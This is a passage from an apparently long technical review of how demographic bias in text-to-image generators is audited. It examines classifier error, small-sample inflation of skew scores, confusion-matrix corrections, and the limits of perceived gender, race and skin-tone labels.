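MiVOLO had the most accurate overall score of the seven existing classifiers, with deviations of 0.9% to 2.9%. Lyu and colleagues also compared each classifier with the human labels prompt by prompt, averaging the absolute errors in the share of men minus the share of women. On Dreamlike, MiVOLO's average error was 0.209, or about ten percentage points in the share of men. FairFace's was about half as large, at 0.108, although its overall score was less accurate.

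MiVOLO overstated the skew of some prompts and understated that of others, so its errors largely cancelled in the average. An auditor who wants only one score for a generator can accept these errors, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to know which occupations are skewed or who uses the scores to choose prompts for debiasing. CLIP-Prob's errors on single prompts were much larger, at 22 to 26 percentage points in the share of men.

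CLIP-Enhance had the smallest prompt errors on all three generators, and its overall scores were within 0.47% to 1.23% of the human ones. It uses three steps before CLIP assigns a gender:

1. A face detector removes images without a clear face.
2. An object detector draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, the image is dropped as a group picture.
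3. The largest person is cropped out, so that CLIP sees nobody else.

Using face detectors to filter images and CLIP to assign gender makes sense, since each does its task well. But the researchers designed CLIP-Enhance after studying the other classifiers' failures on these 6,000 images, and then tested it on the same images. It may do worse on images from new generators, or from prompts that don't ask for a single real person.

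### How discarding images raises a score

Men made up about 72% of the people in the images CLIP-Prob kept, by the same calculation as for BLIP-2. That is almost exactly the proportion among all clear images, so CLIP-Prob did not favour either gender overall. A plausible explanation for its inflated scores is the small number of images it kept. About 1,000 clear images, spread over 100 prompts and three generators, come to between three and four per prompt for each generator.

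With so few images, chance inflates the mean absolute difference considerably. If each image is equally likely to show a man or a woman, and *n* is even, the expected difference for one prompt is

E|men − women| / n = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the images. With 20 images the result is 0.176. With four images it is 0.375, because four images split evenly only six times out of 16. With three images an even split is impossible, and the expected difference is 0.5.

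Real generators are skewed, which leaves less room for inflation. A prompt that yields only men scores 1 with any number of images. Lyu and colleagues publish the human-labelled score for every prompt, so one can calculate the score an auditor would get by keeping three images per prompt at random. The three images either all show one gender, which scores 1, or split two to one, which scores one third. The third column gives the average over the prompts.

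| Generator | All clear images | Three random images per prompt | CLIP-Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SD3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dreamlike | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Random deletion alone could account for the whole overstatement on SDXL and SD3, and for about two thirds of it on Dreamlike. This estimate is derived from published figures and doesn't establish the cause. With four images per prompt, the expected rises are only about half as large, and the paper doesn't report how many images CLIP-Prob kept for each prompt. The filter may also have favoured different genders in different prompts, for instance by keeping only people who closely match a stereotype.

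The human-labelled scores are also somewhat inflated in this way, since they rest on 20 images or fewer, but this doesn't undermine the main finding. The difference between the shares of men and women exceeded 0.2 for nearly 90% of prompt-generator combinations, whereas a fair generator would exceed 0.2 for about 26% of prompts with 20 images each.

Audits of other systems have this problem too. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the data to get an interval doesn't help, because the interval surrounds the inflated value. Removing small groups reduces the inflation, but those groups are then left out of the audit. Likewise, the rule of at least 100 images per prompt limits the expected difference for a fair generator to 0.08, but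 it excludes about a fifth of Flux's object prompts.

A correction exists for squared differences. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes it for the variance between groups: subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. For one prompt with *n* labelled images and a measured difference *d* between the shares of men and women, the equivalent is

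corrected squared difference = (n d² − 1) / (n − 1)

Three men and one woman give a difference of 0.5, and the corrected value is (4 × 0.25 − 1) / 3 = 0. Fifteen men and five women also give 0.5, but the corrected value is 0.21, whose square root is 0.46. The corrected value for a single prompt can be negative. An auditor should keep negative values in the average, because setting them to zero would bring back part of the inflation.

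### When more people become visible

Unlabelled images can also make a search for biased prompts look more successful than it was. Plitsis and colleagues extended their search beyond occupations and asked Mistral for prompts about a person with an object, doing an activity, in a context or in a place. Their published shares of men and women often don't add up to one. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

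| Prompts | Men | Women | Sum | Men as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unguided | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Object, search for men | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Object, search for women | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 22% |
| Activity, unguided | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Activity, search for men | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Activity, search for women | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 48% |
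| Context, unguided | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Context, search for men | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Context, search for women | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Place, unguided | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 55% |
| Place, search for men | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Place, search for women | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 47% |

For objects, the search for men raised the male share from 0.10 to 0.54, but it also raised the female share from 0.00 to 0.26. The search for women also doubled the male share. The main change was in the sum of the two shares, which rose from 0.10 to at least 0.80. The searches found prompts that produce recognisable people, presumably because a picture dominated by an object contains little that a gender classifier can use. Among the labelled people, the proportion of men fell under the search for men, though the unguided figure is based on very little data.

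The search for women among activities has the same flaw. It raised the female share from 0.35 to 0.52, but women were half of the labelled people before the search and barely more than half after it. The searches for men among activities and contexts do not have this flaw, since they raised the male proportion of labelled people from 50% to about 90%.

Plitsis and colleagues don't state how they count unlabelled images. They write that their evaluation is the same as that of Shen and colleagues, which labels the largest face in each image, but that rule doesn't cover images with no face. Each prompt had ten images, yet many of the shares in the printed examples are eighths or ninths, such as 0.625 and 0.8889. That would happen if the researchers divided by the number of labelled images only.

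If so, the missing part of each sum probably consists of whole prompts. When none of a prompt's images has a label, the shares of men and women are undefined, and software may record both as zero. All 12 sums in the table are exact tenths, as they would be if averaged over ten prompts. The unguided result for objects could then come from a single prompt with visible people, all of them men. These results would be far less certain than those of the paper's main experiments, which used 100 prompts each.

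With the curated prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a male share of 0.66 and a female share of 0.37, which add up to 1.03. Unlabelled images can't raise the sum above one, so the two figures may come from separate batches of images.

Unlabelled images have little effect on the main results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unguided shares of men and women add up to 0.96, so labelling more people could raise either share by at most four points. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 the unguided shares add up to only 0.82, and about 62% of the labelled people were men and 38% women. The search for men raised the male share from 0.51 to 0.71, but 11 of those 20 points could come from labelling more people. The search for women raised the female share to only 0.36, which is below 38%, so it may not have shifted the balance towards women at all. For the searched prompts on these generators, the paper reports only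 the targeted group's share, and the other group's share would be needed to work out how much of each rise came from a change in the balance between men and women.

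## What labels for gender, race and skin tone can stand for

Even when a generated image clearly shows one face, a gender or race label can record only a perceived group, the group in which a particular set of viewers would place the person. A census can record people's own answers, but nobody can ask a generated person. The image shows only features that, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* (2023), "viewers interpret as social markers".

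If a label records how viewers perceive a face, a classifier's accuracy depends on which viewers supplied the labels. When annotators in Texas call a face Hispanic and annotators in Madrid call it White, both groups are correct, and the true share of White people differs between the two panels.

### Objections to the labels and the auditors' reply

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* that nobody should determine or predict a person's gender from appearance alone, and that this makes the usual audits "fundamentally inappropriate for the task". They add that existing classifiers perform poorly on transgender people.

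An audit that labels people only "man" or "woman" can't detect that a generator never draws anyone viewers would read as non-binary. Wan and colleagues found that only 6 of the 36 papers they surveyed looked beyond two genders. Removing the fixed list of labels doesn't solve this. Luccioni and colleagues ran a captioning model, which isn't limited to set classes, on images of people in 146 professions. It used a gendered word in 97.66% of the captions and never used "non-binary". Adding a third class is also difficult because non-binary people have no single look, so a classifier would have to learn a stereotype.

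Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) warn in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* that labelling images by race treats race as biological or visually stable. Mucher and colleagues note that racial categories vary between countries. They use the label "Hispanic", although they note that it refers to linguistic origin, so Hispanic people can have any appearance.

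The auditors reply that appearance is what reaches the viewer. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) argues that a generator that draws nurses as women and doctors as men may normalise those roles among its millions of users. Mucher and colleagues imagine a schoolgirl who asks for "a lawyer" six times and gets a white man each time. The images teach her something about lawyers even though the men in them are invented and have no self-identified gender or race. Mucher and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sim and colleagues in which biased output from image generators increased people's implicit bias.

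Perceived labels can also reveal differences too large to depend on the definition of gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) explicitly treats its labels as perceived presentation. The classifier DeepFace labelled as men 99.2% of the people that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew for the prompt "a human being", but 27.5% of those it drew for "someone".

The reply justifies counting perceived groups, but it doesn't justify comparing them with a census, in which people report their own race. Suppose 60% of a population identify as White, 20% as Hispanic and 20% as something else, and viewers would take 30% of the Hispanic people for White. To those viewers, the population looks 66% White and 14% Hispanic. Even if a generator reproduced this population perfectly and the classifier matched the viewers perfectly, the measured total variation distance from the census would be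 0.06. For a fair comparison, the auditor would need to know how viewers perceive the people whom the census counted.

### How the choice of categories changes the result

When Plitsis and colleagues ran the curated prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the merged class of White, Middle Eastern and Latino people made up 77% of the images. In the 2020 US census, about 58% of people were White and not Hispanic, and about 19% were Hispanic. The merged class would cover most people in both census groups, so a generator that reproduced the US population could also produce a figure close to 77%. Comparing that figure with 58% alone would suggest a surplus of 19 points. But the 77% result doesn't show that Stable Diffusion 1.5 reproduces the US population, because nearly everyone in the merged class might look White.

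Merging labels can even reverse a ranking. Balestrio used four neutral prompts to generate 1,600 images with each of two commercial generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. DeepFace has separate labels for White, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

| Class | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0.0% |
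| All three merged | 100% | 97.3% |

GPT Image 1.5 has the higher White share with separate classes, but Gemini has the higher share with the merged class, because DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people Black or Asian. Both rankings are correct for their own categories, but an auditor who published only one would hide that the order depends on how the classes are grouped.

Merging classes can lower a total variation distance but never raise it. If the target is 60% White, 20% Hispanic and 20% other, a generator that draws 80% White people, no Hispanic people and 20% other has a distance of 0.20. Merging the White and Hispanic classes reduces the distance to 0, because the surplus of White people then offsets the shortage of Hispanic people.

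Some audits use "ethnic" to describe skin type. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) measures "ethnic bias" with the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a dermatological scale for how skin reacts to sunlight. Its target is an equal share of each type, which a generator could meet without producing any East Asian faces.

### An audit against US census figures

A large audit by Mucher and colleagues shows the effects of these problems. They based its design on US anti-discrimination law, in which a surname or a neighbourhood can serve as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. They wrote 150 prompts, of which 50 named an occupation, 50 a place and 50 a surname, such as "A person with the last name Chen". They chose these from the most common in each racial group. Every prompt also asked for a plain, photorealistic ID-style portrait of one person.

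Three generators each made 15,000 images, 100 per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every person White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the total variation distance between the shares of these labels and the census shares for that occupation, place or surname. The prompts can include surnames, which hint at race and would spoil an ordinary probe prompt, because the census shares used as the target change with the surname.

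The table shows the average distances, with 95% intervals in the first row.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.310 (0.309–0.320) | 0.312 (0.311–0.322) | 0.452 (0.448–0.462) |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |

All three generators drew too few Black people. The shortage was worst in Google's Imagen 4 Fast, with only 172 people labelled Black. Its Black share was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Flux and Imagen drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few White people and often too many Asian people, for example as CEOs. All three generators did well on surnames with a clear national origin, scoring below 0.1 for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim".

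Two members of the team checked the labels by labelling 300 randomly chosen images themselves. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. If chance agreement was about one third, the two people disagreed with each other on about 14% of the images and with Gemini on an average of about 19%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. Of the disagreements about that category, 59% were between Hispanic and White and 33% were between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini tended to choose Hispanic where the people chose White, but the two people also disagreed with each other about this category.

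### What the labels do to the near-tie

The distances for Flux and Imagen differ by 0.002. Relabelling 30 of a generator's 15,000 images could close that gap if every change moved the distance in the same direction. The printed intervals are narrow because they don't include labelling error, and they don't seem to account for the choice of prompts either. The distances vary so much between prompts that, if the 150 prompts were a random sample of possible ones, the margin of error for Flux would be nearly 0.03 either way.

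Labelling a White-looking person Hispanic doesn't always move the distance in the same direction. The effect depends on which groups the generator already draws too often:

- If there are too many White people and too few Hispanic people, the mistake lowers the distance.
- If there are too many of both, or too few of both, the distance stays the same.
- If there are too few White people and too many Hispanic people, the mistake raises the distance.

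The same classifier error can therefore make one generator look better without helping another. Of the three generators, only Imagen had place prompts for which Gemini's labels consistently showed too many Hispanic people. Imagen also draws too many White people, so swapping labels between these two groups may have changed its distance from the census little. Flux has the same surplus of White people but no consistent surplus of Hispanic people, so the same mistakes could make it look closer to the census than it is. Better labels could therefore put Imagen ahead, but the published results don't give the errors for each generator, so we can't tell whether they would.

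The other main findings are more secure. Labelling errors could explain the gap between Stable Diffusion and the other two only if they added about 14 points more to Stable Diffusion's distance than to theirs. The shortage of Black people doesn't depend on where annotators draw the line between White and Hispanic.

### Correcting errors among several groups

The two-group formula for classifier error extends to any number of groups. Let C(a | b) be the probability that the classifier gives the label *a* to a person whom annotators would place in group *b*, and let p(b) be the true share of group *b*. Then

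measured share of a = Σ_b C(a | b) p(b)

The table of all the values of C is called a confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier reads 10% of White people as Hispanic and 5% of Hispanic people as White, and makes no other mistakes:

| Label given | White | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how the classifier labels the people in one group. A generator draws 60 White people, 20 Hispanic people and 20 others, exactly matching the target. The classifier moves six people from White to Hispanic and one from Hispanic to White, so it reports 55, 25 and 20. The total variation distance is

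½ (|0.55 − 0.60| + |0.25 − 0.20| + |0.20 − 0.20|) = 0.05

for a generator with no bias relative to this target. Meanwhile, a generator that draws about 66% White people and 14% Hispanic people would score 0. The classifier would rank the biased generator above the unbiased one.

An auditor who knows the matrix can solve the equations for the true shares. In this example, the solution for White people is

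p(White) = (0.95 × 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60

and the same method gives 0.20 for Hispanic people. The corrected distance is 0.

An auditor must estimate two error rates for two labels but 20 for five, and the rates for rare groups are estimated from few images. If 60 of 300 checked images showed Hispanic people and the classifier called three of them White, the estimated rate would be 5%, but the real one could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The corrected shares can also be negative. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the non-negative shares that add up to one and best reproduce the measured figures.

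The correction recovers only the labels the annotators would have given. In the earlier example, a population that identifies as 60% White and 20% Hispanic looked 66% White and 14% Hispanic to viewers. If a generator reproduced that population and this classifier labelled it, the classifier's errors would almost exactly cancel the difference, and the audit would show a near-perfect match with the census. Correcting the labels would raise the distance from the census to 0.06. The corrected figure would better reflect what viewers see, but it would be a worse measure of whether the generator had reproduced the population. Gemini's tendency to choose the Hispanic label might likewise bring its counts closer to self-identification than the annotators' were, or it might be an error. Photographs of people who have stated their own identity could help to show which.

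### Skin tone

Measuring skin colour avoids racial categories and can reveal differences that they hide. Wilson and colleagues generated images of people with 93 stigmatised identities, such as having psoriasis or using injected drugs, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their measurement works as follows:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that show skin. The researchers drop images in which skin covers less than 10% of the area.
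2. They convert the colours to CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences for the human eye. L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow.
3. They combine the last two into a hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), which rises as skin becomes more yellow and less red.

Mucher and colleagues used almost the same method. Among people labelled Black, the average skin lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. A count of Black people would not show this difference. But the comparison depends on the race labels. If Gemini gave lighter-skinned Black people a different race label more often in one generator's images than in another's, the averages would differ even if both generators drew the same range of skin tones.

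Lighting is a more basic problem. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images* (2026) reports that automatic white balance and room light drastically alter how skin appears on cameras in laser clinics. The remedy there is to calibrate the camera's colours with a spectrophotometer, which measures colour directly. A generated person has no skin to measure, so an auditor can only estimate what colour a viewer would perceive after allowing for the light in the picture.

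Wilson and colleagues added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt to control the lighting. They report that Stable Diffusion XL produced skin tones 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than the earlier versions. Some of this difference could come from a change in how the newer model renders daylight.

Balestrio instead corrected the finished images, treating the brightest background pixels as white and adjusting all the colours to match. This removes a warm colour cast if the background is neutral, but gets the colours wrong if the background is, for example, a cream wall. Balestrio also excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips from the analysis. For the prompt "a person", the people in Gemini's images still measured darker than those in GPT's, by more than 1.6 steps on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. But Balestrio noticed that the women, who make up most of the people in Gemini's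 images, often wore blush, which makes the cheeks redder and raises the score. Earlier experiments that Balestrio cites found that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step.

Sorting the colours into groups adds another source of error. *TrustSkin* (2025) notes that a small shift in lighting can move a face near a boundary into a different group. The error can also be systematic. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Monk scale's ten reference colours are unevenly spaced in ordinary RGB values, so matching each face to the nearest one puts too many faces in steps 5 and 6.

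Jin and colleagues' own classifier uses facial features as well as colour measurements. It learned these features from synthetic faces of six ancestry groups, including European, African and South Asian. This may make it less sensitive to bad lighting, but two people with the same skin colour could get different labels because their faces have different shapes. The method therefore brings back some of the dependence on ancestry that skin-tone labels were supposed to avoid. Jin and colleagues also accept errors of one step on the Monk scale, yet they merge its ten steps into five groups of two. Four of the nine pairs of neighbouring steps fall in different groups, so a one-step error between them puts a person in the wrong group.

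Skin tone also has no obvious target. Wilson and colleagues compared their generated images with three collections of face photographs, which they say contain too few people with darker, yellower skin. Stable Diffusion XL's images had between 56% less and 36% more variation in skin tone than the photographs, depending on the comparison.

### Clothing instead of gender labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid classifying anyone's gender by stating it in the prompt and counting what the people wear. They combined "A man" and "A woman" with 16 contexts, such as "riding a bike", and looked for 15 items, including dresses, ties and boots. Their score, GEP, is the average difference in how often each item appears:

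GEP = (1/n) Σ_j | f(item j, woman) − f(item j, man) |

When crowd workers identified the items, the scores were 0.02 for CogView2, 0.05 for DALL-E 2 and 0.07 for Stable Diffusion. CogView2's low score is weak evidence of less bias, because it drew fewer recognisable items of any kind. When the prompt also named the item, CogView2 had the highest score, at 0.18 compared with 0.12 and 0.14 for the other two, and it rarely drew a woman wearing a tie even when the prompt asked for one.

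Automating the count brings back classifier bias. CLIP scored jeans differently on women and men, and the gap was about a third of that between images with and without jeans. Zhang and colleagues trained separate detectors on CLIP's text representations, which cut the ratio to about an eighth. The method replaces one gender classifier with 15 clothing classifiers, each of which may err differently for men and women. It also assumes that the chosen items matter, and the main prompts still name only two genders.

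GEP measures how a generator presents men and women, not whom it depicts by default. Zhang and colleagues connect the two by comparing images for "a lawyer" with images for "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer" on four features: suits, shirts, ties and glasses. When people counted the features, the lawyers of unspecified gender were 0.13 away from the male lawyers and 0.35 away from the female ones.

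If the images for "a lawyer" were a mixture of the same men and women that the other two prompts produce, these distances would imply that the share of men is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.13), or 73%. The automatic scores, 0.03 and 0.13, would imply 81%. But the calculation fails if naming the gender changes the clothes. For example, a generator might show "a female lawyer" in a blouse but show lawyers who look like women in a suit and tie when the prompt doesn't specify gender. The formula would then count some of those women as men. With 20 images per prompt, the estimates are also very rough.

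### Comparing images without labelling people

Luccioni and colleagues compared whole images. They combined four gender terms, including "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person", with 17 terms for ethnicity to make 68 prompts, and used three generators to produce 2,040 images from them. A vision-language model turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters. To audit a profession, the researchers checked which clusters its images resembled most.

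This allows for combinations such as Black women without assigning anyone a race or gender. But the clusters reflect how the generators depict the prompt words. The largest cluster, with 40.1% of the profession images, contained mainly images from prompts that included "man" or didn't specify a gender. The most common ethnicity terms in it were "Caucasian", "White", no term at all and "Latinx". The distinction between White and Hispanic, on which Mucher and colleagues' annotators disagreed, is therefore no clearer here.

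The researchers use labels again when they summarise the results and compare the clusters with US labour statistics. They count a cluster towards women if "woman" is among its two most common gender terms. In one of these clusters, the most common gender term is "non-binary". A cluster counts towards Black people if "Black" is among its four most common ethnicity terms, and in one of those clusters the most common term is "Southeast Asian". In the 20% of professions with the most women, where women hold 86.8% of the jobs, the clusters for women contained 83.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 56.3% of those from DALL-E 2. The difference between the models is large enough to be informative, but neither figure is the proportion of images that show women.

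Other methods measure how close neutral prompts are to gendered ones, without using clusters. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with feminine and masculine versions and finds that the neutral prompts are closer to the masculine ones, both in the text representation and during denoising. *SCALEX* (2025) makes similar comparisons inside the generator, such as between "a doctor" and "male" or "female". These methods can help locate where a bias arises. However, closeness to "male" doesn't show how many of the generated doctors would look like men to viewers, and images can also be similar because of their backgrounds or clothes.

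Embeddings can also measure whether a generator draws members of one group as more alike than members of another. Mucher and colleagues found that people labelled Black resembled one another more than people in other groups did, and concluded that this may indicate stereotyping. They compared faces using embeddings from a face-recognition network. Balestrio cites a large US government evaluation of such systems, which found that the rate of mistaking two people for the same person differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups. If this network also separates Black faces less well, their embeddings would be more similar whichever generator made the images. An auditor could check this by running the network on photographs of real people, because a generator couldn't have caused any extra similarity there.

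## Classifier errors that depend on the prompt or the generator

The correction formulas so far use one set of error rates for every prompt. If a classifier does err at the same rates everywhere, the measured difference between two prompts, like that between two generators, shrinks by the factor A0 + A1 − 1 but keeps its sign. For example, if the classifier labels 91% of women and 96.5% of men correctly in both occupations, a true gap of 40 points between doctors and nurses would be measured as 35 points.

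A classifier that takes hints from the setting can invent a gap or reverse one. In this example, the generator draws 30% women for "doctor" and 30% for "nurse":

| | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 30% | 30% |
| Women labelled as men | 15% | 3% |
| Men labelled as women | 1% | 6% |
| Calculation | 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.01 | 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.06 |
| Measured share of women | 26% | 33% |

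The audit reports a seven-point stereotypical gap between occupations that the generator doesn't produce. This error doesn't show in pooled figures. With equal numbers of images for each occupation, the overall measured share is 29.8%, almost exactly right, and the average accuracies are again 91% and 96.5%. Correcting each occupation's share with those averages widens the gap to eight points.

For any two prompts, the measured difference has three parts:

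measured difference = (A0 + A1 − 1) × true difference + p × (difference in A0) − (1 − p) × (difference in A1)

Here p is the true share of women. A0, A1 and p are averages over the two prompts, and every difference is nurses minus doctors. The first part is the familiar shrinkage. The other two come from prompt-dependent error, and in the example they add 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.071. If women were up to eight points more common among the doctors than among the nurses, this error would hide or reverse the difference.

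### Setting and clothing as cues

The clearest evidence that vision-language models use context to label gender comes from images where gender isn't visible. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 images of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded every image with a visible sign of gender. Four open-weight models then had to label each remaining figure "male" or "female". The table shows how often they chose "female" for five of the occupations.

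| Occupation | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scientist | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Hairdresser | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Nurse | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

Unless the annotator missed something, these differences must come from clothes, tools and surroundings. They only partly follow stereotypes. Women make up 92% of US hairdressers, yet every model labelled at least 88% of the faceless hairdressers as men. The models seem to default to labelling people as men unless the occupation is very strongly associated with women. These errors would exaggerate the contrast between nurses and construction workers, but make a generator's hairdressers look less stereotyped than they are.

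When Qwen2-VL was prompted to list visual cues before guessing gender, its list for a construction worker included a high-visibility jacket and a drill. This explanation may not reflect what determined the guess. A second experiment tested the effect of clothing more directly by changing only the colour of one item. In the model's activations, a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's association with "male", and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's association with "female", compared with blue ones. The experiment didn't measure how many labels would change.

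The effect on an audit depends on how many images are this ambiguous. Human annotators could not label 18% of SDXL's images in the test of seven classifiers. Suppose 18% of the images for two occupations showed figures like these, and the rest were evenly split between men and women and correctly labelled. If Qwen2-VL had to label every image, it would label 57% of the makeup artists and 41% of the construction workers as women. Letting the model decline to answer would remove most of this gap. When asked only to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender, but LLaVA called 80% of the delivery drivers men.

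Context has much less influence when gender is easy to see. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), researchers hand-labelled 15,000 images of hospital staff from six newer generators. They found gender unambiguous in the vast majority, because the generators drew strongly marked sex characteristics. The rare hard cases involved surgical masks and head coverings. These are more common in some hospital jobs than in others, so even the few errors they cause probably fall unevenly across prompts.

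There is less evidence for race, and most of it shows models inferring a job from a person's appearance rather than the reverse. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models asked to name a person's occupation relied on attire, a turban or a hairstyle, and often linked Black people with the music industry. For gender, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compared 220 face photographs with 150 phrases about occupations and activities, using an encoder of the same type as CLIP. A model that associates faces with jobs may also use signs of a job to label a person's gender or race, but neither study tests whether adding a stethoscope or a turban changes those labels.

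### What cropping to the face leaves

An auditor can crop each image to the face before labelling it, which removes the room, the tools and most of the clothing. The best classifier in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* crops each image to the largest person, but this keeps the clothes, and the classifier's filters for unclear images may explain why it performed best.

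Faces also change with the prompt, which can affect how accurately classifiers label them. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested three gender classifiers on 13,200 faces generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts varied by trait, race and gender, as in "Front photo of a happy Asian woman". DeepFace labelled nearly all the men correctly, but only 11.7% of the "unhappy" women and 19.5% of the "unsociable" ones. Its accuracy for women exceeded 90% only for the trait "attractive". The accuracy of InsightFace, another face-analysis package, fell from 94.6% for attractive women to 73.0% for unattractive ones. FairFace was much steadier, at 98.6% for happy women and 92.2% for unhappy ones.

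This test scored classifiers against the gender in the prompt, so some of the "errors" could be pictures of women who look like men. FairFace's results make that unlikely for most of DeepFace's errors. If half the people a generator drew for each prompt were women, DeepFace would report about 6% women for "an unhappy person" and at least 45% for "an attractive person", even without backgrounds or uniforms to influence it.

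Doh and colleagues suspect that the faces with negative traits look older, have neutral or downturned expressions and wear less make-up. They cite earlier research in which classifiers relied on make-up around the eyes and lips to recognise women. They haven't yet separated these causes.

Descriptions in occupational prompts change the same features. Plitsis and colleagues report that a prompt for an engineer with "a serious expression" and glasses produced only men on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while one for a doctor with a "warm smile" produced 85% women. Their classifier could have exaggerated this contrast if it missed unsmiling women as often as DeepFace does, but its accuracy on serious-looking women is unknown.

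### Rankings of image generators

The formula for two prompts also applies to two generators given the same prompt. If a classifier is more accurate on one generator's style, the ranking of the generators may reflect that difference in accuracy.

*EquiSteer* (2026), which introduces a debiasing method, provides a striking example with eyeglasses instead of gender. The researchers measured how often people wore glasses with CLIP and with BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images. These are the shares before debiasing:

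| Occupation | SDXL, BLIP-VQA | SDXL, CLIP | SANA-1.5, BLIP-VQA | SANA-1.5, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 88.1% | 9.8% | 52.2% | 0.2% |
| Fashion designer | 40.9% | 34.1% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Librarian | 94.3% | 22.5% | 93.2% | 89.5% |

BLIP-VQA detected glasses on SANA's and SDXL's librarians about equally often, but CLIP's detection rates for the two generators differed by 67 points. At least one classifier must therefore err at very different rates on the two generators. The researchers attribute the disagreement to CLIP, which tends to score the general caption "A photo of a person" higher than one that mentions eyeglasses. If that tendency were equally strong for both generators, it would not explain why the classifiers nearly agree about SANA's librarians but disagree by 72 points about SDXL's.

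Whether debiasing seemed to work on SANA depended on the classifier. The average distance from an even split rose by 0.086 when measured with BLIP-VQA but fell by 0.068 when measured with CLIP. Errors in gender labels are probably smaller, since CLIP is much better at recognising gender.

Smaller errors can still decide a close ranking. Gupta and Brown found 77.0% men for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81.0% for SDXL, a statistically significant difference, but their test doesn't account for classifier error. If both generators drew 19% women, DeepFace could produce these figures by mislabelling 5% of the men from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and nobody from SDXL. If both drew 23% women, it could produce them by mislabelling about one in six of the women from SDXL and nobody from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The check of 50 hand-labelled images included only about 12 from each of the four generators, so it could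 not have detected either pattern. The drop from 81.0% for SDXL to 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is harder to explain by classifier error, because DeepFace would have to mislabel more than a third of the women from SDXL and none from the newer model.

Some generators' images are harder for people to label, too. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers labelled images from DALL-E and FLUX. Their agreement was high for both generators, but they disagreed more often about FLUX's images, which showed a greater variety of people. A generator could therefore have more of its images mislabelled because they are more diverse.

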